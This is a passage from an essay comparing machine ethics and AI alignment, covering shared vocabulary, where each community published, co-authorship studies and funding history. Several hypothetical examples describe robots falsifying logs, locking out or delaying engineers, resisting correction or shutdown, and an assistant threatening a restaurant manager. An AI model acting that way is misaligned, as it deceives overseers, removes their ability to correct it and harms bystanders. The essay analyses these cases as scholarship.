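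The moral description also has gaps. The Andersons' robot cannot falsify its records, because that isn't one of its six actions, so its principle plays no part in preventing it. The robot also treats its perceptions as correct, including whether it has already given a reminder and whether the patient has refused. If a machine could change those records and had a reason to, even an excellent principle would fail.

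MedEthEx shows how a principle can fail when a machine has more options. One of its clauses for accepting a refusal requires only that the preferred action be no more than 1 point worse for preventing harm, 3 points worse for doing good and 1 point worse for autonomy. Applied to actions in general, this clause would endorse an action over an alternative that was a point better on every duty, and would also endorse the alternative over the action. That cannot happen in the doctor's dilemma, where the options always differ by at least 2 points on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the clause was somewhat speculative and planned to revise it if a counterexample appeared. That plan is reasonable for a program that advises doctors on 18 cases, but a powerful optimizer might find a counterexample before the ethicists did.

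Machine ethicists had a method for discovering that their scores had left something out. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that develops principles in dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the scores are missing something. The ethicist can then add a new feature or a finer scale. In one example, a car that can take over from its driver has a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind, and the ethicist has to extend the scale for imminent harm from ±1 to ±2. This amounts to repairing a misspecified objective, but it relies on an ethicist to notice the problem and assumes that the machine will accept the repair.

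We can translate either description into the other. GenEth's principles are meant to sort actions into groups, from most to least preferable. If we number the groups, with higher numbers for better ones, a robot that chooses from the best group is maximizing a utility function. But the numbers add nothing to the ranking, and calling a robot with six actions a maximizer doesn't make it dangerous. We can also call the log maximizer a top-down moral agent with one badly chosen duty. That is accurate too, but it is hard to predict from a list of duties that the robot will try to delay the engineer.

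### Words that almost translate

Some words are common to both fields but change their meaning on the way across.

| Word | Usual sense in machine ethics | Usual sense in alignment | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A machine whose actions people can judge as right or wrong | A system that chooses actions to reach a goal | Many philosophers reserve the word for beings that set their own goals |
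| Value | Something that matters morally, such as honesty | What people care about or, in reinforcement learning, the reward a system can expect | A situation can have a high expected reward and be morally terrible |
| Safe | Unlikely to injure or wrong anyone | Free of harmful behaviour that nobody intended | A weapon can work exactly as intended |
| Utility | The well-being of everyone affected | Any number that the system tries to increase | The log maximizer has a utility function but ignores everyone's well-being |
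| Autonomy | Often a patient's right to decide | A system's ability to act without supervision | A more autonomous robot may leave a patient less autonomy |
| Correction | A better principle or a new case | The power to change or stop the system | A machine might learn from new cases and still resist being switched off |

Two papers from 2026 show the trouble with "agent". In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) consider and reject artificial moral agents as one way of aligning robots with human values. They use "agent" in the philosophical sense, for something that acts on its own goals, desires or intentions. A moral agent in this sense chooses to follow moral standards, and people can hold it to account. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that anyone can build one, partly because it might require something like consciousness, and they see no guarantee that it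 would share our values.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) starts from the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, who define a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. Learning robots easily meet this definition. Knoks and Slavkovik add that, from a machine ethics perspective, any machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent.

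So artificial moral agents are either an unrealistic route to alignment or what everyone who works on alignment is already trying to build. The papers hardly disagree about machines. Van Lier and colleagues reject something that machine ethicists such as the Andersons had not proposed, since the Andersons separated doing the right thing from being responsible for it. The alternative that van Lier and colleagues discuss, in which people teach or encode values in a machine, is close to what the Andersons did. (They think it can't succeed completely either, and would rather make the remaining failures acceptable, much as the designer of a playground puts soft ground under the climbing frame.)

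The word "safe" causes a different problem. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, defines an AI system's safety as its robustness against harmful malfunctions in the situations its designers intended and could foresee. His imagined program CritIs, which terrorists use to attack power and water supplies, counts as safe because it never malfunctions. Baum accepts this odd result because he wants to separate whether a machine works properly from whether anyone should use it. But a hospital manager told that a robot was safe would probably assume that somebody had answered both questions.

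### Attempts at a shared vocabulary

Vishwanath and Slavkovik tried to clear up the confusion by comparing the two fields. They say machine ethics draws on moral philosophy and builds agents that recognise moral features of their surroundings, while alignment draws on political philosophy and looks for values that people with different beliefs can share. They take four objectives for alignment from a survey (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and think the fields overlap on ethicality.

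Vishwanath and Slavkovik's account of alignment fits recent work better than the field's early years. Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which Vishwanath and Slavkovik treat as a way of collecting a consensus. In the early years, MIRI's researchers were more concerned with whether a machine would reliably pursue any goal at all. Controllability, the item on the list closest to corrigibility, is outside the area where Vishwanath and Slavkovik say the fields meet.

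They also suggest that today's AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because training maximizes a number. This confuses the two senses of "utility" in the table. A utilitarian has to count everyone's welfare, while a system can maximize a number unrelated to anyone's welfare. They accept that designers can add norms and constraints to such a system. Their comparison is a good introduction for newcomers, but it won't help anyone translate a result from one field into the other.

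Baum's proposal is more ambitious. He imagines that philosophers have discovered the true moral theory, that flaming letters in the sky have confirmed it, and that engineers have built it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never returns. It has gone to dig wells and weave mosquito nets because, according to the theory, a robot that could help people in the greatest need should not be running errands for a fairly privileged family.

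Baum concludes that we should ask three separate questions about an aligned machine. Its *aim* is the kind of standard it should meet, such as safety, ethics, the law or the user's intentions. Its *scope* is whether we are judging only the outcome or also how the machine achieved it. Its *constituency* is the person or group whose standards count. He illustrates the last two with Peter, who asks his AI assistant to book a table for his wedding anniversary. The assistant gets the table, but possibly by threatening the restaurant's shift manager, which Peter may not mind but other people would.

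These questions help distinguish complaints about the reminder robot. A robot that repeats its reminder every two minutes until the resident gives in achieves the intended outcome in an unacceptable way. The log maximizer fails the doctor, who wanted the resident to take her medicine. A robot that leaves the ward to weave mosquito nets may act morally while failing everyone in the building. Calling all three robots "misaligned" would be correct, but it would not distinguish these failures.

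Baum's framework also gives machine ethics the job, within alignment, of making machines act for the right moral reasons. He thinks a machine trained to behave acceptably, without explicit moral reasoning, is too likely to fail in unfamiliar situations.

The framework is less suited to addressing the fears of the AI risk community. Baum measures alignment by the proportion of a machine's behaviour that meets the chosen standard. A robot that handles 9,999 doses correctly and then locks out the engineers would score 99.99 per cent, the same as one that delivers one dose in 10,000 late. Baum says the sufficient proportion depends on the context, so a hospital could insist on perfection, but it would still be counting failures without weighing their severity. His questions also don't cover whether the machine would let anyone correct it. Somebody could add accepting correction as another aim,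 but this would sometimes conflict with ethics, because a robot programmed to treat its moral theory as true might classify correction as a moral mistake.

Knoks and Slavkovik look for common ground in metanormative theory, which studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common. They think people who work on AI overuse the word "value", and they want to replace it with more exact terms. Actions can be right or wrong, which doesn't come in degrees, and good or bad, which does. Responses can be fitting, and facts can be reasons for or against an action. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child, you have acted rightly, but the promise was still a reason to go.

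A standard reward fits this scheme badly because it is a single number and can't record that an action was good in one respect and bad in another. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer systems with several reward functions, such as one by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, but they criticise that system for ranking its values in a fixed order. A promise may matter more than somebody's welfare in one situation and less in another. The clauses in MedEthEx already allowed for this in 2006, since the outcome of a conflict could depend on how much was at stake for each duty.

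They also argue that we may call a learning agent's behaviour moral only if there is a separate moral reward function to judge it by. A version of Pac-Man that learned not to eat ghosts fails this test because its designers had blended the moral penalties with the game's ordinary points.

Another of their examples, "Cake or Death", shows what is wrong with the answer. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, but it can ask. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is, and the wrong choice earns nothing. If the two possibilities are equally likely, baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. The agent therefore asks, then does whichever it learns is ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik find the example's moral theory very odd, but they acknowledge that by their own criterion, killing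 three people is the morally best action when the reward function gives it the highest score.

We can therefore use the criterion to check whether a machine follows the moral standard in its reward function, but not whether that standard is the one people meant. Baum's definition of ethical behaviour has the same limit because it is relative to a chosen moral standard. Alignment researchers coined the terms "proxy objective" and "misspecification" to discuss whether an objective matches what people meant, and a company that added a moral reward function to its reminder robot would still face that question. If the robot earned moral points for each resident whom the log recorded as content, it could gain points by falsifying that entry, in addition to the one it could already falsify.

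## Where each community worked and published

Machine ethicists and alignment researchers rarely shared departments, conferences or journals, which may have kept their vocabularies from merging. Machine ethicists mostly had university posts in philosophy or computing, and Wallach worked at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. Most could return to their earlier subjects if machine ethics failed.

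SIAI was a nonprofit outside any university, and its staff worked on one problem. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford and its researchers wrote academic papers, but they shared SIAI's worries, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI. Both institutes backed LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Anyone could post there, even without a degree, and Yudkowsky might reply the same day.

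*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, counts such forums among four ways the AI safety community produces knowledge, along with forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading papers other members have posted on the community's forums. She could do all this without opening a journal that published machine ethics.

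### A tally of the AI risk literature

After the 2005 symposium, machine ethicists published in ordinary academic outlets. A 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* contained Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?*, the Andersons' paper on MedEthEx and the Rensselaer group's paper on deontic logic. Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, and Cambridge University Press the Andersons' collection. But the field never had one main journal. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found papers scattered over a wide range of venues, which would have made the field hard for an outsider to follow. The review also called machine ethics "not a very large area of research".

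The AI risk community's outlets are easier to count because *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, posted on LessWrong in 2012, lists 82 entries, from an 1863 newspaper article by Samuel Butler to papers not yet published at the time.

| Where the item appeared | Items | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 16 | Five in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, three in *Minds and Machines* |
| Books, or chapters of an author's own book | 12 | Includes *Moral Machines* |
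| Chapters in edited collections | 12 | Four in *Singularity Hypotheses*, one in the Andersons' *Machine Ethics* |
| Manuscripts, personal websites, blogs and the online journal *Dynamical Psychology* | 12 | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote or co-wrote six |
| SIAI reports and web pages | 8 | Includes *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| Other conferences and symposia | 8 | Four at conferences on computing and philosophy |
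| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 6 | All from 2008 to 2011 |
| Magazines, newspapers and newsletters | 6 | Includes *Wired* and *Philosophy Now* |
| Other | 2 | A lecture at IBM and the afterword to a novel |

About a fifth of the items were journal articles. None appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* or at a machine learning conference. Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, who both worked for SIAI, each have five entries, none of them in a journal. Bostrom has seven, three of them in journals.

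The list is biased for this purpose because its compiler left out most of machine ethics, including an article on the subject only if it discussed AI as a threat to human existence. The tally therefore shows where people who wrote about AI risk published, but is little evidence of how much they read of the other field. It also depends on what counts as AI risk. *AI safety* (2020) searched academic databases for work from 1985 to 2019 on a much wider range of topics, including fairness, privacy and AI policy, and about 40 per cent of what it found was in journals. Such a search would have missed most of SIAI's reports.

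The two communities shared some venues. *Minds and Machines* published Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent in 2004 and later accepted Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*. The conferences on computing and philosophy also suited machine ethicists, and Shulman and colleagues presented *Machine ethics and superintelligence* at one of them. But the conferences on artificial general intelligence mainly attracted people who hoped to build it, and a philosopher who worked on care robots had little reason to attend.

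The AI risk community was also changing where it published at the time of the tally. Nine of the 16 journal articles date from 2012 or were still forthcoming. Four of these nine were in a single volume of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that discussed Chalmers's paper on the singularity, so one well-known philosopher's work had led a journal to publish several other writers. All ten forthcoming items were due to appear in journals or edited academic collections.

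### Why SIAI stayed out of journals

The shift followed a debate within the community. In 2011 Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director later that year, urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals. He then listed the opposing arguments in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise to produce, and their authors had to overcome biased reviewers and a dislike of novelty. Online articles seemed to have had more readers and influence. SIAI could also get its ideas into journals with fewer resources by working with academics who already published there, as Shulman was doing.

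One reader asked whether SIAI and FHI should divide the labour, with FHI writing for journals. Another favoured journals but gave an example of work published on a website influencing academic philosophy. A doctoral student at Rutgers, which has one of the world's leading philosophy departments, had named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI* as inspirations for a dissertation on acting under moral uncertainty.

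Philosophers could find SIAI's work without a journal, and at least one philosophy student did. But the student had to come across it and decide without help that it was worth reading. Several commenters pointed out that academics rely on peer review for this when they don't know a subject well. One went much further, quoting a speaker at a sceptics' conference who saw no reason to treat unreviewed work differently from the ramblings of a notorious internet crank.

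### How outlets keep people apart

Referees can make authors read work they would rather ignore. One of Muehlhauser's commenters argued that reviewers stop authors from misdescribing rival theories or covering earlier work selectively. Yudkowsky could criticise people who proposed "Four Great Moral Principles" for AIs without naming any of them. A referee for a philosophy journal would probably have asked who they were. The referee might also have pointed out that what Yudkowsky called volition resembled what philosophers call informed desire, and that philosophers had argued for decades about whether satisfying such desires is good for people. Yudkowsky might have had good answers, but he would have had to address that debate in his paper.

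Referees can also keep people out of a field. The 2005 symposium had rejected Hibbard's paper on superintelligence, so SIAI's staff had some reason to expect that journals would be slow to accept their work. By publishing their own reports, they avoided bad reviews but also missed useful ones.

Career incentives also led the two communities to write for different readers, since each sensibly wrote for the people who would decide its members' futures. A young philosopher needs refereed publications to get a permanent job, and a careful reply to a LessWrong post doesn't count as one. SIAI's employees didn't need tenure and could spend a month on a series of posts.

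A machine ethicist who wanted to join the discussion online would have met another kind of gatekeeping. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, so even a professor with two books on artificial moral agents would have to earn that trust first.

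Journals were also slow. One of Muehlhauser's commenters, citing figures for several journals, put the average wait for publication at well over a year. Allen and Wallach published *Moral Machines* in 2009 and answered its critics in a book chapter in 2012, which is a normal pace for philosophy. On LessWrong the same exchange could have taken an afternoon. Three years is a long time for one exchange if superintelligence might arrive within your career, so the community's forecasts affected where its members published as well as what they worked on. The pressure to publish quickly has grown since. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

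These habits eventually affect who cites whom. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, searched for "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "robot ethics". The search terms did not include "alignment" or "AI safety". The survey used academic databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, which don't index LessWrong posts, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. It excluded the term "Friendly AI" because, according to a footnote, the term describes theoretical approaches. This was reasonable, since nobody had built a Friendly AI. However, the footnote credits the term to "Yampolsky", apparently meaning Roman Yampolskiy, although Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

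The survey was limited to machines that somebody had built, and the LessWrong bibliography to arguments about machines that nobody could build yet, so each left out the other's field. Both rules suited their purpose, but a newcomer who started from either list would have had little idea how much work the other field had done.

### After 2016

Alignment research then moved into universities, but not into the departments where most machine ethicists worked. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* first appeared the same year on arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. Young alignment researchers could now have academic careers, but mainly in computer science, where researchers build their reputations at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

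Few people were discussing ethics at the leading AI venues. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) counted ethics-related words in the titles of papers at these venues. These words were becoming more common at AAAI and IJCAI, two broad AI conferences, but showed no clear trend at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), ICML or two big robotics conferences. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper with a purely technical title can still discuss ethics at length. Still, a machine ethicist who went to AAAI and an alignment researcher who went to NeurIPS could both attend major AI conferences without ever meeting.

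Machine learning conferences also publish so many papers that an alignment researcher could spend a whole career reading nothing else. *Whose Safety?* (2026) collected 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52,977 came from machine learning conferences and 1,708 from conferences on ethics and society, a ratio of about 31 to 1.

Not everyone in alignment went to the conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for not publishing at machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety skip the established venues and "reinvent" existing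 methods. Machine ethicists could have made a similar complaint about alignment research on learning values from examples.

### What the co-authorship studies measure

Several recent studies count papers and collaborations instead of relying on participants' memories. The two largest compare AI safety with the much bigger field of AI ethics, so they are only indirect evidence about machine ethics. They also mostly cover years after machine ethics and AI alignment grew apart.

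Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to find relevant papers, then had a language model discard those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper got a score based on its matches with the two lists:

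$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}$$

A paper that matched only safety keywords scored 1, and one that matched only ethics keywords scored 0. Roytburg and Miller combined each author's paper scores in the same way, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

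The study's ethics keywords include "machine ethics", "facial recognition" and "hate speech". A paper by a machine ethicist and a researcher who studied biased hiring software would therefore probably count as collaboration within the ethics field. A machine ethicist's paper on teaching a robot to be honest might count as partly safety research, because "honesty" is one of the safety keywords.

The 83.1 per cent is also hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But by their definitions, somebody who scores exactly 1 can't have written any of these papers with somebody who scores exactly 0, because the joint paper would count towards both scores. Since about one collaboration in six did cross between the fields, the calculation must have assigned people with mixed scores, who were 51 per cent of the network, to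 one side or the other. So the figure probably shows how often co-authors lean the same way, which is a weaker claim.

Some of that agreement comes from the scoring itself. If two people paired at random write a paper about reward hacking, the paper pushes both their scores towards safety and makes them look more alike. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the safety and ethics labels among the authors, and the real network was much more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a paper's keywords and its authors' labels, so the check can't separate people's choice of co-author from the effect of the scoring. Scoring each pair of authors without their joint papers would have helped.

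Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that a few people connect the two fields. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and 88.1 per cent ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. (The abstract says 5 per cent of papers, but the results count authors.) With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from some researchers having a great many co-authors, which would also be true in an undivided field.

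Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connected 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent of pairs with one of each. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers were a close-knit group while ethics researchers were scattered, so the division was not quite one between two cohesive groups.

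In *What holds AI safety together?*, two doctoral students in social science mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and chains of co-authors linked more than 95 per cent of these authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central to the network. Many of the people who connected different parts of the network had more than one affiliation, often because they had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

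By then, the old contrast between university machine ethicists and independent alignment researchers no longer held. But the students had picked the papers by hand to represent what people in the field consider its canon, drawing on LessWrong and several reading lists. Readers objected that 200 papers was too few and that the sample missed many papers written in training programmes outside universities. A network built from one community's favourite papers also can't show how far that community is from another.

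Researchers can read and answer one another without writing papers together, so in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of papers. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study counted scores of 1 and 2 as low.

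By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers were "disengaged", scoring low on both scales. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Of the 163 papers that were not disengaged, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on making image classifiers more robust may leave out AI ethics because the topic isn't relevant. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final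 agreement isn't fully independent. The study also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion took place.

Of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields, 31 per cent discussed moral reasoning as a way to make AI systems behave better, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attack, a standard topic in AI safety. Moral reasoning in machines is the subject of machine ethics, so recent work on it may be better connected to safety research than AI ethics as a whole is. But the 31 per cent represents only 18 papers, and moral reasoning was just as common among the 32 papers that attacked the other field.

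## Who paid for the research

Machine ethicists and the AI risk community also had different funders. In the United States, government agencies, including the armed forces, paid for much of machine ethics. The AI risk community depended on private donors, some of whom shared its fears. In 2015, one privately funded programme paid for work by both groups.

### Government money for machine ethics

The Andersons started with very little money. According to *SGER*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave them and Chris Armen $110,631 for 2005 and 2006. In return they promised two prototype programs in limited domains, a position paper, a website and the symposium that AAAI held in autumn 2005. One of the programs was to learn weights for competing duties, a method they had rejected by the time they described MedEthEx in 2006.

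Grantome, a website that copies public grant records, lists a later NSF award of $76,243 to the University of Hartford for a general method of discovering ethical principles. The award averaged about $20,000 a year from September 2011 to May 2015. Another Grantome record, which shows no amount, describes a project on robots for elderly people. The Hartford researchers planned to test their method in a simulated assisted-living facility and then on a real robot, the UBR-1, in a laboratory. All three records list the same NSF programme officer, Ephraim Glinert, so the support may have depended heavily on one official's interest.

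Arkin turned to the Army for funding. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009) reports to the Army Research Office on a project that began in July 2006. The same contract paid for the ethical governor. Arkin already knew the military's funding system well. His slides for a 2014 talk, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin 2014), list six projects for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, along with work for several Army and Navy bodies, from 30 years as a roboticist. Routledge's page for his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, also mentions defence contractors.

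The Army had a practical use for Arkin's work. Slides from Tufts University reproduce part of a 2007 Army call for proposals that he had cited. The Army expected armed robots to become extremely common and wanted them to engage targets "within specified rules of engagement". A person would normally make the final decision, but the Army also wanted researchers to consider robots that could attack without human approval. Arkin's project was already under way by then, so this call did not prompt it.

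A much larger award followed in 2014, when the Office of Naval Research committed $7.5 million over five years to researchers from Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown (Tucker, 2014, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*). Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, said that self-driving cars were already on the roads while researchers were still catching up with the ethical and legal questions. He did not want the military to be "caught similarly flat-footed" where lives were at stake. Bello had co-written the Rensselaer group's 2006 paper on ethically correct robots.

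The award was very large for machine ethics, though it was a typical size for the Pentagon programme that funded it. In *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding*, the Department of Defense announced 24 awards under the same programme for fiscal year 2014, averaging about $7 million each, after receiving 361 initial proposals.

### Private money for AI risk

SIAI's early donors included PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Private donors can fund an institute without having academics review its plans, which suited SIAI because it published most of its own work.

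Some of the grants were small. AI Impacts, a project that studies when AI might match human abilities and what would follow, received $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit Tallinn had helped found. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the two grants would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over.

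The FLI grant came from $10 million that Elon Musk gave in January 2015 for research on safe and beneficial AI. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and that Musk advised, said most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000.

The Future of Life Institute ran a grant competition that drew nearly 300 applicants. It planned to give about $7 million to 37 teams for up to three years, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. The largest known grant, more than a fifth of the money, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy.

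### Machine ethics in the 2015 competition

Three of the 37 projects were plainly machine ethics:

- Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University proposed *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a system that took account of rights, family roles, promises and motives as well as consequences.
- Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padova, proposed *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, for people and machines that have to reach decisions together. She planned to write basic ethical laws as constraints and give the system a way to resolve conflicts between them.
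- Daniel Weld of the University of Washington proposed *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*. He wanted planning programs that would not knowingly violate social norms.

Together FLI recommended $675,000 for these projects, about a tenth of the total.

A looser count gives six. Kaj Sotala proposed *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, which covered moral concepts. Adrian Weller planned to study AI agents that police other AI agents, and Wallach asked for money to hold workshops for researchers from separate fields. Stuart Russell's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* was mostly about how a machine could learn what people want and how long it should deliberate before acting, though the title sounds like machine ethics.

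| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Period or year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | The Andersons and Armen | $110,631 | 2005–2006 | Two prototype programs and a symposium |
| National Science Foundation | University of Hartford | $76,243 | 2011–2015 | A method for discovering ethical principles |
| Office of Naval Research | Tufts and four other universities | $7,500,000 | Five years from 2014 | Robots that reason and act ethically |
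| Open Philanthropy | FLI | $1,186,000 | 2015 | More grants in FLI's competition |
| FLI | Bostrom | $1,500,000 | 2015 | A centre for long-term AI policy |
| FLI | Russell | $342,727 | 2015 | Machines that learn what people want |
| FLI | Rossi | $275,000 | 2015 | Ethical principles for joint decisions |
| FLI | Conitzer | $200,000 | 2015 | A system that makes moral judgments |
| FLI | Weld | $200,000 | 2015 | Planning programs that respect social norms |
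| FLI | Wallach | $180,000 | 2015 | Workshops across separate fields |
| FLI | Anna Salamon | $111,757 | 2015 | Training AI students to reason about risk |
| FLI | Jacob Steinhardt | $88,050 | 2015 | A summer programme for gifted school students |
| FLI | AI Impacts | $49,310 | 2015 | Research on when human-level AI might arrive |
| FLI | Sotala | $20,000 | 2015 | Teaching machines moral concepts |

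The Navy's single award for machine ethics was larger than the whole first round of FLI's programme, so machine ethics was not always the poorer field. But the Navy's money went to one team, while FLI's supported 37. The AI risk community was trying to recruit people as well as solve problems. FLI paid almost exactly as much for Salamon's and Steinhardt's training programmes together as it did for Conitzer's attempt to build a moral machine.

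The fact that three of FLI's 37 grants went to machine ethics does not prove that FLI was biased against the field. That would depend on how many machine ethicists applied and how good their proposals were. The categories also overlap. Weld's project would have fitted well in either field, because he was worried about "utility-seeking behavior" with harmful side effects, a problem that Amodei and colleagues included in their list of safety problems the following year.

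FLI also funded people who did not write about superintelligence. Of the 37 published summaries, 13 mention machines that match or surpass people in general ability. Most of the others cover subjects such as errors in machine learning, legal liability, financial trading or weapons.

### Robots that work and catastrophes that don't happen

The Navy wanted to see the research demonstrated on robots. Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* says the project will end with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically as conditions change and goals conflict. Researchers at Rensselaer worked on the robot's higher-level reasoning. Their RAIR Lab gives the example of a robot that has a duty to help every injured soldier but finds two and has only one health pack. The robot must help one of them rather than freeze and help neither.

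Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, told Tucker that a system for scheduling help for the wounded was a good simple example. But he said he would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended the system to decisions about whom to kill. Bello had stressed rescue work and medicine, but said he could not rule out robots on the battlefield. The ethical questions in the project therefore depended partly on how its funder might later use the answers.

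The award also paid for research with no immediate military use. For example, psychologists and roboticists found that people apply different moral norms to a robot than to a human when one life could be sacrificed to save several.

A funder who wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe can't ask for a demonstration in the same way. In his FLI project, Owen Cotton-Barratt set out to model which kinds of safety research would do most to reduce the risk from superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives soon, direct work on safety is best, but if it is a long way off, it may be better to train researchers and develop theory first. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that future researchers can still work on distant problems, whereas only today's researchers can work on near ones.

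Suppose a donor with $1 million must choose between two proposals. The first team would improve a care robot and expects to prevent ten deaths, at $100,000 each. The second expects to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million, which on average saves 8,000 lives at $125 each. A donor who trusts both estimates will choose the second proposal. Engineers can check the first estimate by counting deaths, but nobody can observe whether the chance of human extinction has fallen by one in a million. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the second proposal costs $125,000 per life, more than the first.

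This is why a donor focused on catastrophe might pay for very abstract research. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed toy models of agents that would not resist correction, and compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's simple 1903 model of a multistage rocket. Such models would have offered little to an NSF reviewer who wanted to see the UBR-1 robot move around a laboratory.

The Duke team shows how researchers adapt to this. In 2015 Conitzer and his colleagues told FLI that their work might lead to advanced AI systems "acting ethically and thereby being more robust and beneficial", which closely echoes the programme's slogan. They added that moral AI might make people more moral too. Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, a page from a Duke research programme, lists a 2018 grant of $205,147 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for using AI to improve human moral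 judgment. The team had put its second argument first, though it need not have changed its views. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* also lists $225,000 from the John Templeton Foundation to team member and philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong for a project on accountability, humility and public discourse.

### Did talk of the apocalypse bring in money?

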